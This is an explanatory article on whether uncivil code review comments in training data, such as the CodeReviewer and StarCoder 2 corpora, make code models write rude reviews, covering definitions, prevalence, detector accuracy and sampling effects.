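# Uncivil code review comments as training data: filter, rewrite or keep?

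## What is an uncivil review comment, and how does it reach a model?

In code review, other developers read and comment on a code change before a project accepts it. On GitHub, the most popular host for open-source software, a contributor opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change), reviewers attach comments to particular lines, and the contributor revises. After one or more rounds, the project merges the change or drops it. In open-source projects the comments stay public, which makes them convenient training material for language models that write code, review it or repair it in response to feedback. Data collected from these projects includes the rude comments along with the rest.

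Suppose a contributor submits this Python function:

```
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

One reviewer writes, "This crashes on an empty list. Check the length before dividing." Another writes, "Did you even run this? Anyone with a week of Python knows it crashes on an empty list. Check the length before dividing." Both reviewers found the same bug and want the same fix. The first comment is civil, although it is blunt and includes no thanks. The second is uncivil because it adds a sneer at the author that doesn't help fix the bug.

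### Uncivil, toxic or merely blunt

Software researchers use two overlapping terms, incivility and toxicity, and incivility is the broader one. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, took their definition of incivility from a study of comments on news reports: "features of discussion that convey an unnecessarily disrespectful tone" toward a forum, its participants or its topics. Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, treat toxicity as a subset of incivility, consisting of rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The word "unnecessarily" matters in the first definition because rejecting code will disappoint its author however the reviewer words it, and that alone does not make a comment uncivil.

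To study incivility, Ferreira and colleagues read 1,545 emails about rejected changes on the mailing list where Linux kernel developers review each other's code. They marked sentence traits that convey a mood or style, which they call tone-bearing discussion features. They found sixteen and classed seven as uncivil: bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name-calling, threat and vulgarity. They classed giving orders abruptly as negative but not uncivil, and the blunt comment above would at worst belong in that category. In *Incivility in Open Source Projects*, Ehsani, Imran and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to 404 locked GitHub threads, most of which the maintainers had labelled "too heated". They added entitlement and insults, and narrowed name-calling to attacks on identity, which makes nine uncivil features.

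Work on training data has used a coarser classification. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) classify comments as civil if their tone is respectful and professional, and uncivil if it is disrespectful or inappropriate. They credit this distinction to Rahman and colleagues (2024).

All of these labels tend to group together profanity, harsh criticism of code, sarcasm and attacks on a person. Anyone deciding what to remove from a dataset has reason to treat the four separately.

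A review comment can contain profanity without insulting anyone, as in "Damn, good catch, it does crash on an empty list." *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) still includes profanities in its definition of a toxic review comment, alongside insults, threats and personal attacks. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, note that many gaming projects do not consider profanity offensive.

A review comment can criticise code harshly without attacking its author, as in "This function is broken and I won't merge it." *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) defines a toxic comment as one that attacks the author instead of critiquing the code, so this comment wouldn't count. Sarker and colleagues, however, classify anger, frustration or profanity aimed at software as "object-directed toxicity", and found it in 49 of the 532 toxic comments they sorted by hand. One of the 49 called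 a piece of game artwork "beyond horrid", which is arguably plain criticism under the 2026 paper's definition.

Sarcasm often has no swear word or explicit insult, as in "Nice, an average that works until somebody uses it." Ferreira and colleagues class it as uncivil, but Sarker and colleagues point out that irony may not fit the definition of toxicity, so a filter built to detect toxicity can miss it. All of these schemes cover attacks on a person, which are also much of the incivility in heated threads. Among the threads that Ehsani and colleagues annotated, mocking targeted people in 59 and code or tools in 12, and even bitter frustration targeted people about twice as often as code. Those threads had already become heated, so the ratio may be different in ordinary review.

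Even trained readers disagree about how to classify toxic comments. In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, two researchers sorted such comments into categories, and their agreement before discussion was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Judging incivility is hard partly because it depends on context. Ferreira and colleagues showed an email to a group of mostly Linux developers at a conference; half judged it civil, 30% uncivil, and the rest could not say. The recipient, who was in the room, explained that it came from a co-worker of twenty years who was not a native English speaker. A training set contains the text of such an email without that history.

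The label also covers a whole comment when only part of it is rude. Ferreira and colleagues call an email uncivil if it contains even one uncivil sentence, and about a quarter of their uncivil emails also contained civil features such as humility. In the invented example, the second sentence contains both the insult and the diagnosis.

### Three roles in training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text and code. Post-training turns this base model into a usable assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a task or style, and training on people's preferences between answers. Some developers add a "mid-training" stage between the two, using selected data. A review comment can appear in the data for any of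 these stages, and its role there matters most.

An uncivil review comment may reach a model as part of its training text. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an open code model and its training corpus. The developers started with roughly 300 million GitHub pull requests, including their review comments, and dropped those that bots had opened, that lacked a permissive licence or that nobody had approved or merged. None of their seven grounds for dropping a pull request concerned tone. Requiring approval or a merge may still remove some of the worst threads by accident, because rejection signals conflict, which is why Ferreira and colleagues chose rejected changes for their study. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes GitHub discussion threads going back to 2011. The source of these threads has no record of edits,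 so each comment appears as first posted, even if its author later softened it.

The other two roles belong to specific tasks, which *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) defines formally. In comment generation, the model receives a code change and has to write the comment a reviewer would write. In code refinement, it receives the submitted code and the reviewer's comment, which serves as an instruction, and has to write the revised code.

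The difference shows in the loss, the number that training pushes down. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_T it can take this form:

L = − Σₜ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given everything before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the developers want the model to learn to produce and 0 for tokens that only serve as context. If the model gives the next token of a rude comment a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 0.2, it adds about 1.6. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of tokens where the mask is 1, and the formula has no term for politeness.

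| Role of the comment | What the model receives | What the loss covers | Does training directly teach the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text before each token | Every token, the comment included | Yes |
| Target in comment generation | The code change | The comment | Yes |
| Input in code refinement | The submitted code and the comment | The revised code | No |

A token whose mask is 0 adds no term of its own, so training never directly makes the model more likely to write it. The token still appears to the right of the bar in later terms. In refinement, the model therefore learns how to change code when "Did you even run this?" comes before the request, but it isn't directly trained to write such comments. Finding out whether the input has subtler effects on the model would take experiments, since they can't be determined from the formula.

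*Kimi-Dev* (2025), a coding model mid-trained on GitHub pull requests, is a recent example of such masking. For part of that data, its developers put a fixed prompt, including the problem description, before the code edit and masked the loss on the prompt.

Real models are seldom trained on comments in only one role, though. Before fine-tuning their model, CodeReviewer, on any task, Li and colleagues trained it to fill in masked spans of review comments and to write whole comments for code changes. A refinement model built on CodeReviewer has therefore already been trained to write comments, whatever the loss mask excludes in its last training stage.

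### The CodeReviewer dataset and four choices

CodeReviewer is a small model by current standards, at 223 million parameters, but most studies of comment generation still rely on its dataset. Li and colleagues began with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects in each of nine programming languages and kept those with at least 1,500 pull requests and a licence that allows redistribution. The resulting pretraining set contains about 2.5 million code changes with comments and 4.3 million without.

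They built a smaller dataset for each task from the same source. The comment generation set has about 118,000 training examples and 10,000 each for validation and testing. It leaves out comments by the author of the change and, where several comments concerned the same piece of code, keeps only the earliest. The refinement set has about 150,000 training examples and 13,000 each for validation and testing. It includes an example only if a later commit changed the commented lines again, on the assumption that the comment prompted the change. That rule could remove some uncivil comments, because the most common response from targets of incivility in the Linux emails was to stop replying. Some uncivil comments remain, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who work with 176,613 examples from this dataset, list them among its faults and warn that models trained on raw comments may amplify them.

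Training and test data come from different projects, which later studies that use the data, such as *Prompting and Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Automated Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), count as a guard against biased results. Li and colleagues score generated comments with BLEU, the usual metric, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the human original. If the original is rude, a model that makes the same point politely may score lower. Li and colleagues also had human raters judge how informative and relevant each comment was, but not its tone.

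Someone preparing such data has four options for the uncivil comments:

- Filtering removes them from the training data.
- Rewriting replaces each with a polite version, usually by a language model, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues do in their CuREV datasets.
- Keeping leaves them as they are.
- Labelling keeps them but marks them, so that the model can learn what they are without producing them by default.

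### How researchers score toxic output

Comparing these options requires measuring what a trained model writes. The standard tool for measuring toxic text in general has been Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly treat scores of 0.5 and above as toxic. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists December 31 as its last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

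*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and several of its criticisms apply directly to review comments. Perspective scores a text without its context. It reads only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long review goes unscored. Jigsaw also retrained the underlying model without version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring old text changed the ranking of models on a public benchmark. And when developers use Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model, the grading won't reveal what the filter missed.

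Developers' language also makes toxicity harder to detect, because words that sound hostile can have harmless technical meanings, as when a programmer "kills" a process. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) tested five detectors, four of them general-purpose, and found none good enough for practical use on developers' messages. The detectors did worse on code review than on chat.

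*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual way of getting text from a model to score. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, and cut each in half. The model receives the first half and writes 25 continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

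Both figures describe the worst of 25 continuations, which makes them easy to misread. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would mean that only about 2.6% of single continuations were toxic. The figures also depend on the date of scoring. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a later version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic, so results from different years are not comparable unless they are rescored together.

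RealToxicityPrompts relies on a classifier that detects overt abuse better than veiled abuse. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) addresses veiled abuse with 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half toxic and half benign, written by the language model GPT-3. About 98% contain no profanity or slurs, and training existing classifiers on them improved detection of implicit hate in text written by people. However, ToxiGen covers hate speech about groups, not comments like "Did you even run this?", so a good result on it is weak evidence of how a model will treat the author of a pull request.

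## How common are uncivil comments, and how well can they be detected?

Uncivil comments are rare in ordinary code review data, and most counts put their share close to 1%. The most relevant count for training comes from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who used a language model to label 176,613 comments from the CodeReviewer dataset. The model marked 1.23% of them, about 2,170 comments, as uncivil. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) found toxicity in 946 of 124,757 GitHub conversations (0.76%). In 2020, Raman and colleagues reported 0.6% for conversations from 2012 to 2018. Sarker and colleagues ran an automatic detector over 101.5 million GitHub pull request comments, and it flagged 0.74%.

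Two other datasets have far higher shares of toxic comments. *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR* (Sarker, Turzo and colleagues, 2022) describes the detector used in that survey. The researchers trained it on 19,651 review comments, of which 19.1% are toxic. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that detects toxic comments and suggests polite versions. Its detector was trained on 38,761 comments, of which 10,120 (26%) are toxic. These shares depend on how the researchers picked the comments, so they don't measure how often reviewers are rude.

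| Data | Unit | Share | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer, Ben Sghaier and colleagues | Review comment | 1.23% uncivil | Language model |
| GitHub 2024–25, Rahman and colleagues | Issue or pull request conversation | 0.76% toxic | Language model, with people checking 1.5% |
| GitHub survey, Sarker and colleagues | Pull request comment | 0.74% toxic | ToxiCR |
| ToxiCR training set, Sarker and colleagues | Review comment, selected by score | 19.1% toxic | Two people |
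| ToxiShield training set, Anindya and colleagues | Pull request comment, selected by quota | 26% toxic | Two people |

### Why the figures differ

A conversation counts as toxic if any comment in it is toxic, so the toxic share of the same data is higher when researchers count conversations instead of comments. If 0.2% of comments were toxic and spread at random, about 1% of five-comment conversations would contain a toxic comment. This effect alone should make the figure for conversations higher than the one for CodeReviewer comments, but it is lower.

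Differing definitions probably explain part of this. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call a comment uncivil if it contains harsh language, sarcasm, a passive-aggressive tone or a personal attack. Rahman and colleagues told their model that harsh technical criticism can be non-toxic if it stays professional. A curt "this is wrong, redo it" could therefore count as uncivil in the first study but non-toxic in the second.

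The share of toxic comments also depends on which projects are sampled. In the GitHub survey, at least 1% of comments were toxic in 421 of the 2,828 projects, while fewer than 0.02% were toxic in 324. Gaming projects were about seven times as likely as others to be in the most toxic group, and projects with more stars also tended to be more toxic. Since CodeReviewer draws on the most-starred projects in each language, its share of toxic comments may be above GitHub's average.

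Rahman and colleagues combined pull requests with issues, where users report bugs and ask for features. Calculated from their counts, the toxicity rates were about 0.56% for pull request conversations and 0.85% for issue conversations. Toxicity differed more by pull request outcome, appearing in 0.23% of accepted pull requests and 1.19% of those not accepted. StarCoder 2's requirement that pull requests be approved or merged therefore probably removed much of the toxicity.

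The gap between 0.6% and 0.76% is weak evidence that GitHub has become more toxic. The older figure comes from the STRUDEL classifier, which was trained on 611 issues. According to *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, only about half of what STRUDEL flagged in a large random sample of issues was toxic. Rahman and colleagues themselves warn that the two studies used different methods and projects.

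The 19% and 26% come from deliberate enrichment. Sarker and colleagues expected a random sample of review comments to be less than 1% toxic, which would leave a classifier too few examples to learn from. For the larger part of the ToxiCR set, they scored 2.1 million comments from the OpenStack project with Perspective API. They kept all 4,118 that scored above 0.5 and added 1,800 from each of five lower score bands. Two people then labelled the lot. (Anyone reading around the subject may meet a figure of 4.4% for this dataset, in Zhuo, Yang and Peng (2025), *Combating Toxic Language*, but the original paper counts 3,757 toxic comments in 19,651.)

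Anindya and colleagues scored 15 million pull request comments with a retrained ToxiCR and split the scores from 0.10 upwards into five bands. One annotator read through the bands until they had found 2,100 toxic comments in each, and a second annotator rejected 380 of these 10,500. The non-toxic comments came from a random sample of 30,000, minus those containing words on a profanity list. Including the low bands captured sarcasm and condescension that a sample of high-scoring comments would have missed. However, the researchers chose the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments, so it doesn't measure how common toxic comments are.

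### What kinds occur

For the GitHub survey, two researchers read 600 of the comments that ToxiCR had flagged and confirmed 532 as toxic. Of these, about 58% contained profanity, 18% trolling, 17% insults, 13% self-deprecation, 3% identity attacks and 2% threats. Sarker and colleagues treat insults, identity attacks and threats as severe, and about 22% of the toxic comments contained at least one of them. 72% of the toxic comments fell into more than one category.

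Profanity is the most common type partly because of the method. ToxiCR's labelling rules count all swearing as toxic. Its developers note that "That's fucking amazing! thanks for sharing." is toxic under their rules but not under Jigsaw's guideline. The 532 also include only what ToxiCR flagged. In the rejected Linux patches that Ferreira and colleagues read by hand, the most common forms of incivility were frustration, name-calling and impatience, all of which a reviewer can express without swearing.

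Deleting everything ToxiCR flags will therefore remove a lot of swearing, a smaller amount of abuse and probably little of the quiet contempt.

### How detectors work and what they miss

The simplest detector is a word list. ToxiCR has one with 85 profane words, plus patterns that undo disguises such as repeated letters or a symbol in place of a vowel. A list takes little compute and catches plain swearing, but it misses rude comments that contain no listed words, such as "Did you even run this?" It can also flag harmless comments. Anindya and colleagues' list removed 1,359 of 30,000 random comments (4.5%), all of which an annotator had already judged non-toxic. That is six times the share ToxiCR flags across GitHub, so many of the removed comments were probably harmless.

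Training adjusts a classifier until its output, a probability between 0 and 1, fits the labels that people have given to a set of comments as closely as possible. Perspective and ToxiCR both work this way. ToxiCR's developers tried ten algorithms and got the best results from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They also clean the text first, for example by removing web addresses and programming keywords such as "catch".

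General-purpose classifiers misread technical terms such as "kill", "abort" and "dead" because they were trained on general online discussion, where such words often accompany hostility. One reviewer in the benchmark study wrote of some code that "they don't seem to be needed, so let's kill them", and most of the detectors labelled the comment toxic. The detectors also misread "daemon" (a program that runs in the background) and "naked pointer" (a C++ term).

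A detector's precision is the share of the comments it flags that are toxic, and its recall is the share of toxic comments that it flags. On general online comments, *A Benchmark Study* found a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.99 for Perspective. On code review comments, these fell to 0.40 and 0.76. Another general-purpose classifier, DPCNN, kept its precision at 0.71 but had a recall of only 0.29.

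Deleting the ambiguous words before classifying can hide abuse, because developers sometimes use them abusively. The same collection of messages includes "go kill yourself", which looks harmless without "kill". STRUDEL takes a similar approach, swapping technical terms for neutral filler. Retraining on developers' own messages worked better. It raised DPCNN's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) on code review from 0.41 to 0.88.

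ToxiCR, trained on review comments from the start, reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 on its own dataset. Technical vocabulary accounted for about 40% of its errors, both false alarms and misses. It wrongly flagged a comment that recommended the command "die" for a non-fatal error, as well as comments about WTF (Web Template Framework), a part of the WebKit browser engine. It missed a harsh remark about "all this junk" because reviewers in its training data mostly use "junk" innocently.

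ToxiShield's detector, also a BERT classifier, scored 0.98 for precision and 0.96 for recall on its test set. It missed 36 toxic comments, and Anindya and colleagues attributed 81% of these to tone and context, including sarcasm, mockery and passive aggression. A classifier that has learned to associate cheerful words with goodwill can miss an insult that uses them. One false alarm was a request to "convert anal.autoname into 'int'", where "anal" is short for "analysis".

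A third approach is to ask a large language model to judge each comment from written instructions. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024. They gave it the code change along with the comment and had it write an ideal review comment before classifying the reviewer's. The code change shows what a word like "kill" refers to, so this approach should make fewer mistakes with technical terms.

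In the tests so far, though, language models have missed many toxic comments, with two models on different datasets each missing about half. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model also from 2024, had a precision of 0.96 on ToxiShield's test set but a recall of only 0.48. Rahman and colleagues tested the much newer Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters, on 898 conversations that people had labelled. It classified all 696 non-toxic ones correctly but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Some of these misses may be disagreements about definitions, since a model that doesn't count friendly swearing as toxic will score badly against annotators who do. The strongest models of late 2026 may also do better.

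### What rarity does to precision

Published detector scores mostly come from enriched datasets, and precision can collapse when toxic comments are rare. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of civil comments (its false positive rate). ToxiCR's results on its own dataset are similar, at 87% and 2.4%. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

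precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

At a prevalence of 19.1%, as in the ToxiCR set, this gives a precision of 91%. Now apply the same detector to the CodeReviewer comments, taking the 1.23% as correct:

| | Uncivil | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the dataset | 2,172 | 174,441 |
| Flagged | 1,955 | 3,489 |
| Not flagged | 217 | 170,952 |

The detector flags 5,444 comments, and only 36% of them are uncivil. Deleting all the flagged comments would remove only 2% of the civil ones, a small loss of data, but labeling them all as uncivil would mislabel nearly two thirds of them.

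The assumed false positive rate of 2% is questionable, because ToxiCR flagged only 0.74% of all comments in the GitHub survey. Of the flagged comments checked by hand, 89% were toxic, which implies a false positive rate below 0.1%. The rate was probably lower than on the ToxiCR dataset because that dataset contains many comments that Perspective flagged as possibly toxic, whereas most ordinary comments are bland and easy to classify. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 174 civil comments, and its precision would be 92%.

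Other attempts to use these detectors on new data have gone worse. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) used ToxiCR and a Llama model to look for toxicity in bug-report discussions. It selected 203 threads that both tools flagged as toxic or that one flagged with very high confidence. Human raters confirmed toxicity in 81 of them (40%).

ToxiShield's detector did even worse when Rahman and colleagues trained a copy and ran it on 5,000 of their conversations. Its F1 score for toxic text was 0.15, compared with 0.97 on its own test set. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the detector was built to read up to 128 tokens of a single comment, not a whole discussion. But it shows that a detector can score well on one dataset and poorly on another. Before using a detector to filter a corpus, it makes sense to read a few hundred of the comments it flags in that corpus.

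Recall is harder to check, because the missed comments are scattered among a huge number of unflagged ones. Perspective gave high scores to 4,118 of about 2.1 million OpenStack comments. Sarker and colleagues measured its precision on their dataset at 0.45, and at that rate about 1,850 of the high-scoring comments would be toxic. If just one in a thousand of the remaining comments is toxic, Perspective missed about 2,100. Its recall would then be below 0.50, compared with 0.70 on the enriched dataset.

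### How far to trust the 1.23%

The CodeReviewer figure depends entirely on Llama's judgement. To check that judgement, two of the researchers classified 100 random comments by hand and compared their agreed labels with the model's. They report perfect agreement on civility, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 1.00.

A random sample of 100 comments is far too small to measure recall. At a prevalence of 1.23%, it contains 1.2 uncivil comments on average and has a 29% chance of containing none (0.9877¹⁰⁰). Kappa is undefined when both raters call every comment civil, so the reported 1.00 suggests that the sample contained at least one uncivil comment, but most likely no more than three. Agreement on so few comments shows only that Llama can recognise some incivility.

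If Llama misses half of all uncivil comments, as GPT-4o and Nemotron did with toxic text, the true prevalence would be about 2.5%, and a sample of 100 would include none of the missed comments 29% of the time. Finding no misses in 100 comments is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 3% of the whole dataset being uncivil and overlooked, which is more than twice as many comments as Llama found.

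Ben Sghaier and colleagues defend the sample size by citing a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points. That margin applies to a share near 50% and is of little use for one near 1%. They also compared Llama with two newer models on relevance, clarity and conciseness, but not on civility. Given how language models have done elsewhere, the 1.23% seems more likely to be an undercount, though it could be too high if Llama marked some blunt but civil comments as uncivil.

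Rahman and colleagues did a much more informative check. A small language model labelled every conversation and scored it for signs such as escalation and subtle criticism. A second program used those scores to pick out the 1,874 conversations that the model had most likely mislabelled. Two people reviewed them and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The reviewers then read 5,000 of the remaining conversations. The model had labelled 4,800 of these non-toxic, and four of those were toxic.

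A rate of four in 4,800 across the roughly 122,000 conversations in that group would mean about 100 missed toxic conversations on top of the 946 found, putting the true share slightly above 0.8%. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 30 to 260 missed conversations.

The same approach would work for CodeReviewer. Collecting 100 uncivil comments by random sampling would mean reading about 8,100 comments. It would be quicker to read the comments Llama marked as uncivil, to measure its precision, and then a few thousand it marked as civil, to estimate how many uncivil comments it missed. Rahman and colleagues needed about 16 person-hours for their 1,874 conversations. At that pace, all 2,172 comments Llama marked as uncivil would take about 19 person-hours.

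## Will a model trained on uncivil comments write them?

A model that copied its training data faithfully would be uncivil about as often as the reviewers who wrote that data. Real models copy less faithfully, so their rate could be lower or higher. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often models write uncivil review comments, so the evidence consists of this argument from imitation, some toxicity tests of older code models and a few hints from agents in use today.

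### What pure imitation predicts

In comment generation, training raises the probability of the comments that reviewers actually wrote. Suppose many reviewers had commented on the same code change x. The average loss on that change would be lowest if the model gave each possible comment y a probability equal to the share of reviewers who wrote it. Suppose also that the model achieved this for every change and then drew each token at random according to its probabilities. The following would then hold:

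uncivil share of output = average over x of Σ P(y | x) = uncivil share of data

The sum runs over all uncivil comments y. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that 1.23% of the comments in the CodeReviewer dataset were uncivil. At that rate, the model would write about 12 uncivil comments in every 1,000. If their labelling model missed half of the uncivil comments, it would write about 25. Even at the lower rate, a team that received 100 comments from the model would have a 71% chance of getting at least one that was uncivil.

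Whether a model writes uncivil review comments depends on what share of the review comments in its training data are uncivil, even if review comments are a small part of that data. Pull requests supply 19.5 billion of the 913 billion unique tokens used to train the largest model in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, or about 2%, and they include code as well as discussion. Even if they contained only comments, and 1.23% of that text were uncivil, uncivil text would make up fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000. But a good model's predictions depend on the preceding text. StarCoder 2's training data marks where each review comment starts, and after that marker the best prediction is whatever reviewers tend to write there.

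### Why the real rate may be lower

Developers often lower a model's temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the tone of a comment depended on a single choice, with a probability of 0.0123 for an uncivil opening and 0.9877 for a civil one. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would square both numbers before rescaling, and the uncivil opening would appear about once in 6,400 comments instead of once in 81.

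Another common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 95%, and discards the rest. Uncivil openings among the discarded tokens would never appear.

But neither method accounts for tone. Suppose 99 different civil openings each had a probability just under 0.01 and one stock insult had 0.0123. The insult would be the most likely opening, and a model that always chose the most likely token would start every comment with it. Real reviews are probably far less extreme, since reviewers share many stock civil openings such as "Can we". Sarcasm is a more realistic problem. "Nice, an average that works until somebody uses it" starts with the same word as sincere praise, so the model can begin it without choosing an unlikely first token.

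Post-training should lower the rate further. When people compare a model's answers, they will usually prefer a polite one to a sneering one, and training on those preferences shifts the model towards politeness. Developers can also ask for a tone. For *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write code reviews in the tone each participant preferred, such as polite, direct or collaborative.

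The order of training matters here. Ben Sghaier and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on 15,000 review comments. If that sample was typical, it contained about 185 uncivil comments, and the model went through the data five times. These comments were the last thing it learned from, so they could have undone some of its earlier training in politeness. (Fine-tuning on narrow data can also cause emergent misalignment, which goes well beyond tone.)

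### Why it may be higher

The 1.23% is an average over calm and tense situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of reviews are tense and 15% of the comments in them are uncivil, compared with 0.5% in the other reviews. The overall share would still be about 1.2%. A model that learned this pattern would write 150 uncivil comments per 1,000 if people used it only in tense reviews.

Incivility does seem to cluster like this. Imran and colleagues describe a "derailment point" in toxic GitHub threads, a comment where the discussion turns negative before anyone has written anything toxic. A model given the thread could use that comment to predict that hostility comes next. Rahman and colleagues also found that toxicity was more common in pull requests that projects did not accept. If that is because reviewers are ruder about careless code, a model could learn to write ruder comments about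 it too.

Some training formats give the model further cues. StarCoder 2's developers put the project's name at the start of each pull request, and projects vary widely in how toxic their comments are. The model could therefore learn which projects' reviewers swear. The developers replaced usernames with numbers, which makes it harder for the model to learn how a particular reviewer writes.

The best experimental support for this kind of matching concerns bugs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on GitHub code. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples than after the correct ones. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction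 to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little.

The researchers concluded that Codex was better described as continuing its prompt in the same manner than as trying to help the user. If tone carries over from the prompt as bugs do, a base model given a hostile thread will tend to continue it with hostility. The researchers did not test tone, though, and the effect may be much weaker in current assistants, which have had far more post-training than Codex.

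### What researchers have measured

The researchers who warn of this risk in code review did not test for it. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui gave an early form of the warning in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) and repeated it in their 2026 paper. In both papers they trained a model on the original comments, but they scored its comments only with BLEU, which does not measure tone.

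The 2026 experiment had nearly everything needed to test directly whether a model trained on uncivil comments writes them: 5,000 code changes set aside for evaluation and a prompt for labelling comments as civil or uncivil. If the model simply matched the rate of incivility in its training data, it would write about 60 uncivil comments in 5,000. Running the prompt on the generated comments would have given at least a rough answer.

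The nearest direct evidence comes from tests of older code models, none of which involved review comments. The Codex researchers looked at the comments that programmers write in source code to explain it. They thought fine-tuning on code might make the model's comments less prejudiced than the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, because code comments are more neutral than most text on the internet. Alternatively, the model might fall back on what it had learned from general text and differ little from GPT-3.

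The researchers prompted Codex and GPT-3 to write about particular genders, races and religions, and counted the words that appeared near each group's name. Codex reproduced similar biases to GPT-3, with less variety. For example, both models used "terrorist" and "violent" more often near "Islam" than near other religions. The researchers tentatively judged that Codex would do less harm on average, because people usually give it precise and neutral prompts, but that its worst output would be about as harmful as GPT-3's.

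They also ran the same word count on the comments in Codex's GitHub training data and found that negative and profane words were not especially common near the names of groups. The bias in Codex's comments therefore probably came from its earlier training on general text. Similarly, a rude sentence in a model's review may not come from the review dataset, so cleaning that dataset may not be enough to prevent it.

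*StarCoder* (2023) reports a more conventional toxicity test. The developers gave three models 10,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and collected one response to each. They counted how many responses a toxicity classifier flagged and how many contained a word from a list of offensive terms.

| Model | Flagged by classifier | Contained a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, a general language model | 0.74% | 1.43% |
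| StarCoderBase, a code model | 0.42% | 1.12% |
| CodeGen-Multi-16B, a code model | 0.21% | 0.82% |

Both code models produced less toxic text than the general model. StarCoderBase did so even though its training data included discussions from GitHub issues and pull requests. This is mildly reassuring, but the prompts were ordinary web text, and a model that produces less toxic text from those prompts might still write uncivil code review comments.

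StarCoder 2's developers ran a similar test in 2024, again with 10,000 prompts, but reported the average probability of toxicity that the classifier gave to the output rather than the share of toxic responses. StarCoder 2 scored 0.05 at 3 billion parameters, 0.08 at 7 billion and 0.05 at 15 billion, while StarCoderBase scored 0.04 at all three sizes. A classifier gives even harmless text a probability slightly above zero, which is probably why the large StarCoderBase scored 0.04 here when only 0.42% of its responses had crossed the threshold in the earlier test.

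The pull requests that StarCoder 2's developers added as a separate source may not be the cause of the higher scores. All three sizes of StarCoder 2 trained on the same 19.5 billion tokens of pull requests, so these can't by themselves explain why the middle size scored worst. StarCoderBase also trained on pull request discussions, mixed in with its issue data, and the two generations differ in many other sources. Isolating the effect of rude text requires two models whose training data differs only in that text, as in the experiments that remove toxic text before pretraining.

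A more relevant test of StarCoder 2 would be easy to run, because its weights are public. A researcher could give the model a pull request in the format it was trained on, stop at the marker that opens a review comment, and let the model write the comment. Repeating this with calm and hostile threads would measure how often the model writes uncivil comments and how much the thread's tone affects that rate.

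### Reviews by today's agents

AI agents now review many real pull requests. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 review comments by three agents (GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex) from 341 Python projects. They scored the comments for relevance, clarity and conciseness, but not for civility, using the same model as Ben Sghaier and colleagues. The sarcasm in their title came from a developer rejecting one of Copilot's suggestions.

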